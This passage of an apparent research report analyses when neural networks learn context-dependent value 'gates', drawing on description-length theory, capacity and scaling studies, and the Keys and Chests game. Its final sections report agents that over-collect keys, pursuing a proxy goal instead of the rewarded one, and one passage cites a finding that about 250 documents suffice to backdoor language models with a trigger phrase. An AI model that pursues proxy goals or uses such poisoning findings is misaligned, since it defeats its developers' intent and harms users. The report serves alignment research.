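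Even so, the easy feature dominated the last hidden layer. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that it accounted for over 50% of the variation in activity, against about 5% for the hard feature. Researchers often summarize activity by keeping only the few directions in which it varies most. Two directions were enough to read the easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on the hard one stayed at chance with fewer than four.

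Learning order explained part of the imbalance, since training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Another part arose because a hard feature can be computed in more ways, which spreads it over more directions. Features present in 10% of examples also took up less of the activity than equally difficult ones present in 50%.

A gate on the key's value has all these disadvantages. It depends on a combination of signals, the network learns it after the ungated response, and it makes a difference only when a key is left over. The combination "f and c" is much easier than the sum of four bits, so the imbalance might be smaller. But a researcher who looked only at the strongest signals could still conclude that the network values keys everywhere.

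Some networks show the opposite bias. Image classifiers with residual connections represented an object's shape more strongly than its colour, although they learned colour first. Small networks trained with Adam and moderate dropout, which switches off random units during training, slightly favoured the hard feature by the end.

Intervening on the network's activity gave clearer evidence in the 2024 experiments. Lampinen and colleagues could reverse the network's output for the hard feature, without changing its output for the easy one, by pushing the activity along the hard feature's direction. The push needed was smaller than for the easy feature because the hard feature's signal was weaker. The equivalent test for a gate is to change the network's internal signal for the chest and see whether the value of the key changes.

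## How much data it takes to justify a gate

The capacity reply starts from the claim that the complexity a gate adds should be weighed against the error it removes. This requires a common unit. Marty and colleagues treat learning as data compression, so both can be measured in bits. For the key, their approach gives a formula for how much training data is needed to justify a gate.

### The price of a gate in bits

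Suppose a sender and a receiver have the same set of examples, but only the sender has the labels and wants to transmit them in as few bits as possible. The sender can describe a model that predicts the labels, then send whatever the receiver needs to get from the predictions to the actual labels. A label to which the model gives probability P takes −log₂ P bits, so good predictions take few bits and confident mistakes take many. Under the minimum description length principle, the best model is the one with the smallest total number of bits for both parts of the message.

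Some bits go on noise that no model could predict. Leaving those out, the expected total for N examples is

total cost = L + N·D,

where L is the number of bits that describe the model and D is the average number of extra bits per example caused by its errors. L stays fixed while N·D grows with the data, so a crude model can have the smallest total on a small dataset and lose to a more complex one on a large dataset.

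Let G be the number of extra bits in the description of the gated model. Let π be the fraction of examples that show a leftover key, and Δ the number of bits the ungated model loses on each of them. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, show that a rule which saves Δ bits on a fraction π of inputs saves about π·Δ bits per example overall. The gated model therefore has the smaller total once N·π·Δ is greater than G, which happens at

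N* = G/(π·Δ).

Suppose G = 200 and Δ = 2. A loss of 2 bits means the ungated model gives the right answer a probability of ¼.

| Examples with a leftover key | Bits saved per example | Crossover N* | Leftover keys by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1 | 2,000 | 100 |
| 0.5% | 0.01 | 20,000 | 100 |
| 0% | 0 | never | none |

If there are no leftover keys, the gate makes the description longer without saving anything, however large the dataset. Otherwise the crossover comes after the same number of leftover keys, however many other examples the dataset contains. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in language models. Across models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, 250 documents were enough to teach a response to a trigger phrase, but 100 were not.

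The figure of 200 bits is invented, and the estimates from earlier sections are lower. The prior of a single threshold unit favoured the ungated form by at most 1.7 bits. If 5% of examples show leftover keys, 1.7 bits would put the crossover at 17 examples, and the 50 bits needed for Carlsmith's pointer to one of 2⁵⁰ concepts would put it at 500.

The fixed loss of 2 bits is a simplification too. Suppose every example contains a key, and the ungated model has learned that 5% of keys are worthless but not which ones. It loses 4.3 bits on each worthless key and 0.07 on each useful one, or 0.29 per example on average, so N* is about 700. If only 0.5% are worthless, N* is about 4,400. Making worthless keys ten times rarer raises N* by a factor of about six, instead of the ten that a fixed loss would give, because the model loses more bits on each worthless key when they are rarer.

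We can also convert errors in a numerical value estimate to bits. If the agent assumes that returns follow a bell curve around its estimate with standard deviation σ, an error of 1 amounts to 1/(2σ²·ln 2) bits. That is 2 bits for σ = 0.6 and 0.18 for σ = 2. In the noisier game, the crossover at 5% therefore rises from 2,000 examples to about 22,000.

### Measuring the cost of a model

Listing a network's weights is a poor way to estimate L, because a network with a million weights would take millions of bits even if it computed something trivial. Prequential coding avoids sending the weights. The sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks and agree on a training procedure. The sender encodes the first label using the untrained network's prediction, the receiver decodes it, and both train their networks on that label. They repeat this for each remaining label. By the end,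 the receiver has the same trained network as the sender, although the sender has transmitted only the encoded labels.

The early labels take more bits than the later ones because the network hasn't learned to predict them yet. The estimate of L, the model's description length, is the total of these extra bits. For example, suppose the first 100 labels take 1 bit each, the next 100 take 0.6, and all later ones take 0.1. The estimate is then 100 × 0.9 + 100 × 0.5 = 140 bits.

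Blier and Ollivier's *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) applied the method to the MNIST images of handwritten digits. It compressed the labels to 4,100 bits, about 2% of their original size, with a network that was 99.5% accurate on new images. Retraining after every label would take too long, so Marty and colleagues retrained from scratch only at exponentially growing dataset sizes.

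By this measure, a model is simple if the network learns it from few examples. A gate that depends on the parity of five context signals would fit in one line of Python, but it has a long prequential code because gradient descent needs many examples to find it. So G now includes the difficulty of learning the gate, which the number and size of the weights don't measure.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) describes this kind of estimate as useful but not rigorous. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) has since provided part of the missing rigor by proving that, for networks that fit their training labels almost perfectly, the expected excess is an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights. This is of limited help with a gate because G is the difference between two description lengths, and the difference between two upper bounds can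 overestimate or underestimate it.

### Colour against shape

Marty and colleagues tested the trade-off by training networks to decide whether handwritten digits in coloured images were 5 or more. The digit's shape always gave the right answer, while its colour was easier to learn but right only 75% of the time. A model that uses only colour, with confidence that matches this accuracy, has a loss of 0.81 bits per image. The description-length account therefore predicts that networks will use colour until the dataset is large enough for the bits saved by using shape to exceed the extra bits needed to describe a model that uses it.

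To estimate the cost of each model, the researchers trained networks on data in which they had shuffled every cue except one. They then trained new networks on the original images, using datasets of many sizes, and checked which cue each network relied on with the same kind of shuffling test as Shah and colleagues. Networks trained on few images relied on colour, and the change to shape came at about the predicted dataset size.

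They repeated this with less reliable colours and with a third cue, a watermark. Across all the variations, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. The switch came earlier when colour was less reliable, as it should if the loss per example is in the denominator.

This is good evidence that how fast a network learns each cue separately predicts which cue it will use when both are available. It is weaker evidence that gradient descent minimizes description length, because the predictions came from the learning curves of similar networks. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, give a reason to doubt the second claim. They started recurrent networks at exact, compact solutions to small formal languages, such as strings of matched brackets. Gradient descent moved the networks away from these solutions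 and worsened their predictions on test strings, with or without the usual penalties on the weights. A search that scored networks by description length generally kept the exact solutions or found shorter ones that were nearly as accurate.

The digit task also differs from the key in ways that could matter. It trains a small network on images by supervised learning, so the network's behaviour doesn't affect what data it sees. Its candidate models use separate cues, like the two features in Qiu and colleagues' experiments, whereas both models of the key's value use f. Marty and colleagues note that real networks shifted gradually and seemed to use some of both cues near the switch, so a gate on the key's value might only partly close.

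### Shortcuts that get in the way

Measuring a shortcut and its replacement separately could make N* too low, because the shortcut can slow down the learning of the replacement. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies labels that depend on whether two input bits differ, with a third bit that usually matches the label. Without the third bit, a two-layer ReLU network can learn the rule from a number of examples roughly proportional to the number of input bits. The paper proves that this many examples is no longer enough when the third bit is present and exceptions, where it doesn't match the label, become vanishingly rare as input bits are added. The network then gets almost every exception wrong.

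This happens because the network soon predicts the common examples correctly and confidently, so they produce almost no gradient. The network therefore stops learning the real rule from them, and there are too few exceptions to learn it from instead.

If exceptions remain a fixed fraction λ of the data, the network can recover. In a simplified model of a single unit, the real rule gains strength at the rate 2λ(1 − λ)·ln((1 − λ)/λ), which is 0.28 at λ = 5% and 0.053 at 0.5%. This fivefold slowdown is close to the sixfold increase in N* calculated above for an ungated model that is given the frequency of worthless keys. In simulations with enough exceptions, the network learned the rule, but some of its units kept the shortcut, much as in Qiu and colleagues' experiments.

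Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test with reinforcement learning in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*. They rewarded GPT-2, a small language model, for continuing a film review positively if the prompt had a target feature and negatively if it didn't. In one task, the target feature was a rating above 6 out of 10, and the word "review" was a shortcut because it usually appeared with high ratings. They used description length to measure how hard each feature was for the model to detect.

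With the easiest target features, the model did well even when the shortcut never failed in training. With harder ones, the model stopped following the shortcut only when more of the training prompts were exceptions: 1% in one task, 5% in the rating task, and 50% in a task that depended on counting spaces. This fits the formula, in which a larger G requires more exceptions for the same N.

When the model abandoned the shortcut, it didn't always learn the right condition. The training data never included the target feature without the shortcut, and in most tasks the model had mixed results on that combination in testing. In the task about spaces, it also began to fail on prompts with both features, possibly because it had learned to write negative reviews regardless of the prompt. An agent that sees mostly leftover keys might likewise learn that keys are worthless.

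### More data can favour the wrong gate

In the watermark experiment, a larger dataset made the networks less robust. Marty and colleagues divided the images equally between two environments. Red meant 5 or more in the first and less than 5 in the second, so colour alone was useless. They also flipped 15% of the labels before choosing the colours, which limited a model that used only shape to 85% accuracy.

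The watermark was a column of 32 black or white pixels at the edge of the image. Each of the two environments had its own 50 patterns. A network that memorized all 100 patterns could identify the environment, use it to interpret the colour, and predict every label. Such a network has a gate, because the watermark determines how the colour affects its prediction.

At intermediate dataset sizes, the networks relied on shape. With more data they switched to the watermark and colour, as the account predicts, since a model that uses only shape loses 0.61 bits per image and the gated model loses almost none. Giving each environment more patterns delayed the switch. But the gate depends on recognizing the training environments, so it would be useless with watermarks the network had never seen, while the shape rule would work equally well. Simplicity bias helped here by keeping the networks on the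 robust rule for longer.

This experiment supports the capacity reply's prediction that networks will learn gates, but it doesn't guarantee that the gates will use the right cue. It also shows why we need to distinguish the amount of data from its diversity.

Suppose an agent already has a gate for whether a chest remains. In another 2% of states, a chest remains but a solid wall blocks it, and the agent loses 2 bits by overvaluing the key. The agent could learn to detect blocked chests, which takes 2,000 bits, or memorize which training mazes have them, which takes 8 bits per maze. Either would save an average of 0.04 bits per state.

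| Training mazes | Cost of memorizing | Cost of detecting blocked chests | Cheaper gate | Crossover N* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 800 bits | 2,000 bits | memorized mazes | 20,000 states |
| 1,000 | 8,000 bits | 2,000 bits | blocked chests | 50,000 states |

More data from the same 100 mazes never makes the agent switch to the correct gate, because both gates give the same benefit and memorizing stays simpler. Adding mazes changes which gate is simpler, but the agent then needs more data before either is worthwhile. The formula also assumes independent examples. A thousand consecutive frames of one leftover key are nearly identical, so they provide far less evidence than a thousand leftover keys in different mazes.

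*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana et al., 2025) varied the amount and diversity of training data separately. In one task, a transformer saw a sequence of balls drawn from an urn and had to predict the next one. It could estimate the urn's contents from the balls it had seen, which works for any urn, or it could memorize the training urns and work out which one it was seeing. With a moderate number of training urns, transformers switched from the general method to the memorized urns as training continued. More urns delayed this switch, and the delay grew faster than the number of urns.

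Their formula for the crossover also divides extra complexity by the loss saved, but it raises the result to the power 1/(1 − α), where α reflects how quickly the returns from further training diminish. If α were 0.5, making leftover keys ten times rarer would multiply N* by 100. The simple formula may therefore underestimate how much data it takes to justify a gate when exceptions are rare. With three constants fitted to some training runs, their model also closely predicted the transformers' behaviour in others.

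### Paying part of the cost in advance

How much a network must learn to adopt a model depends on what it already knows. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining, the initial training on broad data, does some of the learning that a complex model requires. The network would then switch to the complex model with a smaller dataset for the final task. They did not test this, but other work supports it.

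*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) derives the effect exactly for diagonal linear networks, in which each input feature has its own pair of weights. Training selects the solution with the lowest total penalty among those that fit the fine-tuning data, and the penalty for using a feature depends on how strongly the network used it in pretraining. For one choice of small starting weights (c = 0.01, equal in both layers, with the output weights reset to zero before fine-tuning), the penalty for a feature with a coefficient of 1 is 1.81 if the feature is new and 0.23 if pretraining already used it at that strength. With other starting weights, pretraining makes no difference to the penalty.

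These networks can't build a gate because they only add features together. The result suggests that pretraining would help most if it taught the network to use the combination "key and chest". Experience with keys and chests separately might make c easy to detect, but the network would still have to learn the interaction.

*Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) fine-tuned versions of the language model RoBERTa on data that fit both a grammatical rule and a rule about a surface feature, such as sentence length. Models with more pretraining needed fewer examples that contradicted the surface rule before they adopted the grammatical one. Those pretrained on 100 million or 1 billion words reliably adopted the grammatical rule only when 1% of the examples contradicted the surface rule. The standard RoBERTa, which had far more pretraining, usually followed the grammatical rule without any such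 examples when the surface rule was about which words appeared.

That last result matters for the row of the first table with no leftover keys, where the gate is never justified because G is positive. If pretraining made the gated value simpler than the ungated one, G would be negative and the network would learn the gate even though nothing in the final training data required it.

Even a positive G could become very small. Donoway and colleagues distinguish between teaching a model something new and eliciting something it can already do. If pretraining has left the network with 16 equally plausible rules for valuing keys, picking the right one takes only log₂ 16 = 4 bits. At 2 bits each, two leftover keys, rather than 100, would be enough to justify the gate.

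Pretraining can also simplify the wrong gate, because a network that has already learned to tell wall textures apart needs fewer bits to memorize which mazes have blocked chests. In the example above, the correct gate would then need fewer bits than the wrong one only if pretraining cut the bits needed to detect blocked chests by more than 1,000, or if there were many more mazes.

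## What a larger network changes

The description-length formula weighs a gate only against the error it removes, and leaves out everything else the network has to learn with the same units. The third step of the capacity reply is that a large network has units to spare, so a gate displaces nothing useful. The best evidence for this step is in *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026), which found that a small network can fail to learn a rare task because common tasks take up its units, even when it has enough units to learn the rare task alone.

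### Which features a network has room for

Their simplest network learns a mixture of tasks. It passes 1,024 input numbers through a hidden layer of N units, and each task has its own output layer that computes answers from those units. The network computes only weighted sums. Each task depends on its own features, which are particular combinations of the inputs, so the tasks compete for hidden units but don't otherwise conflict.

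Huang and colleagues define the utility of a feature as

u = π·λ,

where π is the fraction of examples that come from its task and λ is the feature's strength, meaning how much of the task's target depends on it. A feature of strength 0.5 in a task that makes up 1% of the examples has a utility of 0.005. Leaving out a feature adds its utility to the network's average error, so the best network of width N keeps the N features with the highest utility.

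A rare feature therefore has a critical width, the smallest width N at which the Nth most useful common feature is no more useful than the rare one. If the utility of common features falls as 1/rank², the 100th has 1/100², or 1/10,000, of the top feature's utility. A rare feature with that same utility therefore needs a width of about 100.

The following calculation, original to this report, applies this to the key. Suppose the key term, which responds to a key whether or not there is a chest, is the tenth most useful thing the network can learn and has 1/100 of the utility of the most useful. If a fraction p of states contain a chest, the interaction term, which makes the response depend on the chest, removes (1 − p)/p times as much error as the key term.

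| States without a chest | Utility of the gate, relative to the top feature | Width needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1/1,900 | 44 |
| 1% | 1/9,900 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 1/99,900 | 317 |
| 0% | 0 | no width is enough |

Making the exceptions ten times rarer roughly triples the width needed. These numbers are sensitive to how quickly utilities fall. If utilities fell as 1/rank, the width needed in the second row would be 9,900.

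The theorem supports the capacity reply, but for a different reason. Whether a network of a given width includes a gate depends on how many other features are more useful, not on the share of the network the gate takes up. The network leaves the gate out below the critical width, and adding units above that width has no further effect on the gate.

The network should rarely have too little capacity for the chest detector itself. The proof that the network keeps the most useful features still works if tasks share a feature, and a shared feature's utility is the sum of its utilities in each task. An agent uses its chest detector to find and open chests as well as to value keys, so the detector's total utility is high. The connection between the detector and the key's value doesn't share in that total, so it has to compete for capacity based on its own utility.

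### Learning a rare task and losing it again

Gradient descent also has to hold on to what it learns between one rare example and the next. Huang and colleagues show that this depends on the residual δ, the total utility of the common features that the network has not yet learned. At each step, the common tasks push the hidden units with a gradient no larger than

2√(u₁·δ),

where u₁ is the utility of the most useful common feature. When δ falls to a hundredth of its value, this limit falls to a tenth.

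In a small network δ stays large, because the common tasks need more units than the network has. Updates from those tasks keep changing every unit, including any that have begun to respond to the rare task. Huang and colleagues work this out for a single unit and two tasks. If the unit has turned slightly towards the rare task, each step on the common task multiplies that alignment by about 1 − 2η, where η is the step size. With η = 0.01, 13% of the alignment is left after 100 common steps and 0.004% after 500, so learning the rare task starts almost from zero at the next rare example. In their simulation, with the common task in 90% of examples, a single unit learned the common task. With two units, each specialized in one task, so the network learned the rare task too.

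The researchers tested the theory on mixtures of 32 tasks, some much more common than others. In the simplest version, each task had one feature, so the theory predicts that a network needs a width of k to learn the kth most common task. Networks with widths from 1 to 64 matched this almost exactly. In versions with several features per task, the theory also predicted the error on each task. Wide enough networks learned a task that made up only 0.25% of the examples. When the researchers extended some of the narrow networks' runs from 100,000 steps to a million, the tasks that had not fitted still showed no improvement.

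A task's complexity mattered as well as its frequency. Huang and colleagues measured complexity by the number of features needed to account for 90% of a task's signal. This number was 5 for every task in most experiments, but in one set it rose from 2 for the most common task to 12 for the rarest. A complex task spreads its signal over many features, so most of them have low utility and only a wide network learns them. But a few of the rarest task's features were useful enough that networks learned them before some features of more common tasks.

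To isolate forgetting, the researchers withheld the rarest task for up to 1,280 steps and then supplied all the missed examples in one batch, which kept the task's overall frequency the same. Narrow networks learned something from each batch but lost it before the next, while wide networks kept enough to build on. An agent that sees leftover keys only in occasional mazes would face similar gaps between examples.

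### From 4 million to 4 billion parameters

Huang and colleagues then trained language models of the OLMo family, which has public code and training data. They assigned each of 100 randomly chosen words a hidden number from 0 to 99 and added two artificial tasks to ordinary text. In the comparison task, the model was given two of the words and had to predict one of two label words, depending on which number was larger. In the addition task, it had to predict the word whose number was their sum modulo 100. Each task had 10,000 possible pairs, and the models trained on half of them.

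The training run had about 50,000 batches of 1,024 sequences. The tasks appeared at rates from about 1,000 examples per batch to one example every ten batches. Larger models learned the comparison task at lower frequencies than small ones did, and they got both training pairs and unseen pairs right. On the addition task, only the larger models at the higher frequencies first memorized the training pairs and later learned the general rule.

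Size mattered most when examples were rare:

- At 10 to 100 comparison examples per batch, models of every size followed roughly the same path. When their general language performance was equal, so was their performance on the task. Larger models just got there with less data.
- At one example per batch, the smaller models stopped improving on the task, one size after another, while the larger ones continued.

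One example per batch adds up to 50,000 over the run, or about ten for each training pair. So the small models did not fail for lack of exposure to the task. Models also did worse when 100 examples arrived together every 100 batches than when one arrived in every batch.

The gradients showed the predicted interference. For the units most involved in the comparison task, the researchers measured how closely each update from ordinary text matched the direction that would improve performance on the task. A value of 0 means the update has no effect on the task, and 1 means it points in the same direction. In the model with 20 million parameters, the value averaged 0.10 and varied by about 0.09, so ordinary text kept changing these units in ways that affected the task. In the model with 1 billion parameters, it averaged almost exactly 0 and varied by about 0.02.

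Huang and colleagues also point out that making a task more frequent in the training data may teach it more efficiently than making the model larger. For the key, that means adding training mazes with leftover keys.

### When the network has to infer the context

The theory explains how a network finds room for a rare skill, but not how it learns when to apply one, which is its main limit for the question of gates. The network never has to work out which context it is in, because the researchers label every example with its task and use the matching output layer. If an agent had a separate output layer for mazes without chests, and something else selected it at the right moment, that layer would easily learn to output 0 for a leftover key.

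The tasks also never require different values for the same feature, whereas a key should have a value of 1 in one context and 0 in another. A network that computes only weighted sums of its inputs can't form f·c, so the table of widths above treats the gate as a ready-made feature. The exact widths may not apply to real networks either. The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills* mentions a competing account of scale based on superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions. Such a model would have room for more than N features.

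The language models had to infer the context, because they weren't told which task they were doing. The 100 words also occur in ordinary text, where other words follow them, but two unrelated words at the start of a document are a distinctive sign of the artificial task. A leftover key, by contrast, looks just like a useful one, and differs only in that something else is missing.

An older result is closer to this situation and counts against the capacity reply. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) trained image classifiers on data where a misleading cue usually gave the right answer, then measured the error on the group of images they classified least accurately. In one experiment, the narrowest network misclassified 12.4% of this group in training and 25.6% in testing. As width increased, the training error fell to zero but the test error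 rose above 60%. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, the test error was 26.6% for a small model and at least 42.4% for models large enough to fit every training image.

Average test error improved with size in the same experiments, so anyone who checked only the average would have missed the problem. The wide networks probably memorized the exceptions, as Shah and colleagues' networks seem to have done. Stronger regularization, which penalizes complicated solutions, reduced large models' error on the worst group. The networks in the 32-task experiments couldn't memorize examples because every batch contained new ones, so extra width is more likely to produce a gate when the agent keeps meeting new leftover keys.

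### The case that larger models are simpler

The capacity reply is that simplicity bias comes partly from limited capacity, so the bias should weaken as networks grow. Evan Hubinger argued the opposite in *Inductive biases stick around* (2019). His argument starts from double descent, in which test error falls as networks grow, then rises, then falls again. According to OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, test error peaks when a network is just large enough to fit its training data.

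Beyond that peak, every network has zero training error, so a larger one can't do better by fitting the data more closely. Hubinger concludes that the improvement must come from the biases of training. If those biases favour simplicity, then among networks with zero training error the larger ones are simpler. Hubinger adds that a larger network can be more complex before training error reaches zero. A literal description of a larger network's weights would also probably be longer, because the weights contain a lot of noise, so the claim is about some "essential complexity" that leaves the noise out.

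Commenters objected that the second descent disappears if training stops once held-out performance stops improving, as is common in practice. Another objection was that "simple" can mean smooth or quick to describe, and these can conflict. A tall square wave, for example, is quick to describe but far from smooth. A gate is similar, because "only while a chest remains" is a short condition that makes value jump suddenly.

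Applying the argument to the key raises another problem. Double descent concerns test examples of the same kind as the training data. If neither the training data nor the test data contains leftover keys, a network can have very low test error with or without a gate.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem*, directly measured language models' bias toward simplicity. They generated number sequences from short formulas, such as (2 + i)·i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15. They defined a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest formula that produces it. The probability that GPT-3 models gave to a sequence fell exponentially with its complexity, and the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, gave simple sequences a higher probability than much smaller models did. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* similarly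 reports that larger forecasting models were more consistently biased toward simple continuations.

These results are about the models' outputs, which can be simple even if the computation behind them isn't. A model has to recognize the formula behind 0, 3, 8, 15 before it can predict 24, and a larger model may do this better because it has learned more. So a stronger preference for simple sequences doesn't imply that a model would learn to value a feature in every context instead of only where it is useful.

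Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, claims more generally that networks with more parameters take less memory to store after training. Wilson calls the reason an open question but suggests it involves flat solutions, where many weights can change without affecting the error much. Those weights need little precision, so they take few bits to store. As a network grows, flat solutions take up a larger share of all the weight settings that fit the data, which makes them easier to find during training.

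### Simpler at equal performance, but larger in total

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly by describing a model through the steps needed to train it. At each step, the model being described (the student) generates possible training examples, and a second model (the teacher) picks one. The description records only the picks. Each pick takes almost no bits to record when the two models agree and more when they differ. Anyone with the untrained student and the list of picks can reproduce the trained student exactly, and the length of the list doesn't depend directly on the number of parameters.

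Qiu, Finzi and colleagues counted the bits that models across a hundredfold range of sizes needed to reach the same performance, and found that larger models needed fewer. Groups of up to eight models that averaged their predictions also needed fewer bits than a single model, despite having more parameters in total. They caution that part of the advantage comes from the extra computation that large models use to reproduce the training, and that a better method might compress the small models further.

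The comparison changes if each model trains on an amount of data suited to its size, as developers usually try to ensure. Larger models then take fewer bits per parameter to describe, but more bits in total. In an invented example, a model with ten times the parameters needs half as many bits for each, so its description is five times as long. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, similarly found that the rate at which such models take in new information grows more slowly than their capacity.

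So larger models can be simpler than small ones that perform equally well, and still contain more information by the end of training. They use some of the extra information to improve their predictions. This mostly resolves the apparent conflict with Huang and colleagues, whose larger models learned more tasks and so performed better. However, these measurements cover whole models, and a single gate is far too small to show up in them.

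### What this means for the gate

If c = 1 throughout training, learning the gate doesn't improve performance, however wide the network is. If larger networks have a stronger simplicity bias, they should then be slightly more likely to value keys everywhere. If some training states contain a leftover key, the gated value performs better, so the outcome no longer depends on a preference among equally good solutions. Extra width can then help the network learn and keep the gate.

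A wider network can also compute some gates that a narrower one can't. A single ReLU unit can compute f·c, but reversing the key's value whenever the context changes takes at least two units, and a condition that depends on the parity of many signals takes more.

What width can't do is reduce the weight penalty of a simple gate, because the minimum of √2 holds for a hidden layer of any width. An original calculation shows when this matters. Suppose that training minimizes the average squared error plus β times the weight penalty, and that a fraction r of states contain a leftover key. The ungated value then has a total of r + β, and the gated value has a total of √2·β. The gate is better when

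r > 0.41·β.

With β = 0.01, leftover keys must make up more than 0.41% of states. For a key that is useful only when eight conditions hold, the weight penalty is 3 instead of √2, and the threshold rises to 2%. Neither threshold depends on width, so both are the same for a network with ten spare units as for one with a million.

In these models, training responds to the difference in complexity, and the gate's share of the network has no effect. Once a network is wide enough to hold the gate, the data and the penalty determine whether the gate is worth learning. Extra width similarly stopped affecting the prior in the infinite-width limit.

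### Width, depth, attention heads and pretraining

A "larger" model usually differs from a smaller one in several ways at once. Attention heads, for example, are the separate copies of the attention mechanism that run side by side in each layer of a transformer, and larger transformers often have more of them. The OLMo models varied as follows:

| Model | Layers | Units per position (width) | Attention heads |
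|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 8 | 64 | 8 |
| 20 million | 16 | 192 | 8 |
| 300 million | 16 | 1,024 | 16 |
| 1 billion | 16 | 2,048 | 16 |
| 4 billion | 16 | 4,096 | 32 |

Most steps in this table change the number of layers or heads along with the width. The step from 300 million to 1 billion parameters changes only the width, including the width of the layers between attention layers. In batches that contained the comparison task, the whole update aligned more closely with the task's direction in the larger model (0.08) than in the smaller one (0.04). This suggests that width helps by itself, although the smaller model's value varied by as much as its average.

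Extra attention heads might help a gate form sooner. In Zhang and colleagues' simplified attention model, extra units shortened the plateaus between stages of learning. Huang and colleagues didn't vary the number of heads separately, so their results can't show whether this happens in full language models.

Depth may make it harder for a network to use a feature only where it is useful. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier controlled experiments in which nonlinear networks relied on easy but less reliable features, and deeper networks relied on them more. In Jarvis and colleagues' experiments, adding a second hidden layer also made the network learn its contextual corrections long after the shared response. This evidence is thin, but it is a reason not to assume that adding layers has the same effect as adding units.

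Pretraining is a separate factor from size. All the OLMo models were trained on the same text in the same order, so the larger ones had no advantage in data. Commercial models often differ in both size and training data, so it is hard to tell which explains a difference in behaviour. Goldblum and colleagues found that GPT-2 with random weights already preferred simple, repetitive sequences, and that pretraining strengthened this preference. But pretraining can also teach a model the concepts that a gate needs, as it did for the RoBERTa models that learned grammatical rules from few or no exceptions. A large pretrained model may therefore have a stronger general preference for simplicity than a small one and still need fewer examples with leftover keys to learn when a key is worth having.

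## What reinforcement-learning agents did when a useful object stopped being useful

The key and the chest come from a real experiment. In 2019 Matthew Barnett suggested training an agent where keys are scarce and then moving it to where they are plentiful. Koch, Langosco and colleagues turned the idea into a maze game in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an early version of the paper by Langosco and colleagues. The game became a standard example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal other than the one it was rewarded for in training.

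### Keys and Chests

Touching a key adds it to the agent's inventory. Touching a chest while carrying a key opens the chest and uses up the key. The agent gets a reward only for opening chests. Every training maze had twice as many chests as keys. The researchers trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated mazes, then tested it on mazes with twice as many keys as chests.

In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Sometimes it headed for the pictures of keys in the top right corner of the screen, which only show its inventory, and spent the rest of the game trying to collect them. The paper describes this behaviour but doesn't report how many keys the agent collected, though its learning curves show a much lower return in the test mazes than in training.

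The agent's attempts to collect the keys in its inventory suggest that it responded to the sight of a key, whatever surrounded it. The rest of its behaviour is harder to interpret. Surplus keys were useless even while a chest was still locked, because the agent already carried enough keys to open it. To value keys only when they were useful, the agent had to compare the number of locked chests with the number of keys it held. An agent that checked only whether any chest was still locked would also collect every key before opening the last chest. The over-collecting could therefore come from a network that values keys in every context or from one whose test for when keys are useful is too simple.

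Training could not distinguish between these possibilities because the training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, which made every key useful. That means c = 1 throughout training, and even the capacity reply doesn't predict a gate in that case. The experiment shows that agents can overvalue a means, but it doesn't settle which side is right when training includes a few exceptions.

### Frequent signals as a rival explanation

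For the keys, Koch and colleagues favour the frequency explanation mentioned earlier, because keys give the agent a signal more often than chests do. An agent can't open more chests than it has picked up keys. Early in training, when it moves almost at random, it also reaches many chests without a key and can't open them.

This explanation predicts much the same behaviour as simplicity bias, but without assuming a preference for simple functions. To separate the two, researchers could make picking up a key as rare as opening a chest. The agents' overvaluing of keys should then fade if frequency caused it and persist if simplicity did. The original experiment didn't vary frequency and simplicity separately.

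Frequency can explain why the agent put keys ahead of chests, but not why it valued keys even when they were no longer useful. Every key in training was useful, so a network that already valued keys only when they were useful would have received just as many signals about their value as one that valued them in every context.

Koch and colleagues also include a version of the capacity reply in their list of reasons why agents learn proxies. If the true reward is hard to predict, a larger model may be less likely to learn a proxy, because it can model the reward itself. They did not test this, because they used a single architecture.

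### Adding mazes with surplus keys

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* rebuilt the game and varied the training mazes. Most had 3 keys and 10 chests, and a fraction α had 10 keys and 3 chests. The agent could see its inventory and the position of every key and chest, so it had all the information it needed to value keys only when they were useful. A game ended after the agent opened three chests or took 128 steps. As in the original game, the difficulty for the agent was noticing that it already had enough keys.

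The researchers never trained agents on the proxy goal of collecting keys as well as chests. To test whether an agent was pursuing a similar goal, they measured the average number of keys it carried in mazes with surplus keys. Carrying more than three suggests over-collecting, because there are only three chests. Agents that earned less true reward in these mazes carried more keys, so incompetence alone does not explain their lower reward.

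With ordinary training, which draws each maze at random from a fixed mixture, agents collected surplus keys unless at least about 10% of the mazes had them. Training lasted 400 million steps, with 256 new mazes every 32,768 steps, or about 3.1 million mazes in total. At α = 1%, an agent would have met roughly 31,000 mazes with surplus keys and still over-collected. In the description-length formula, 100 leftover keys were enough to favor a gate, assuming an invented length of 200 bits for the gate.

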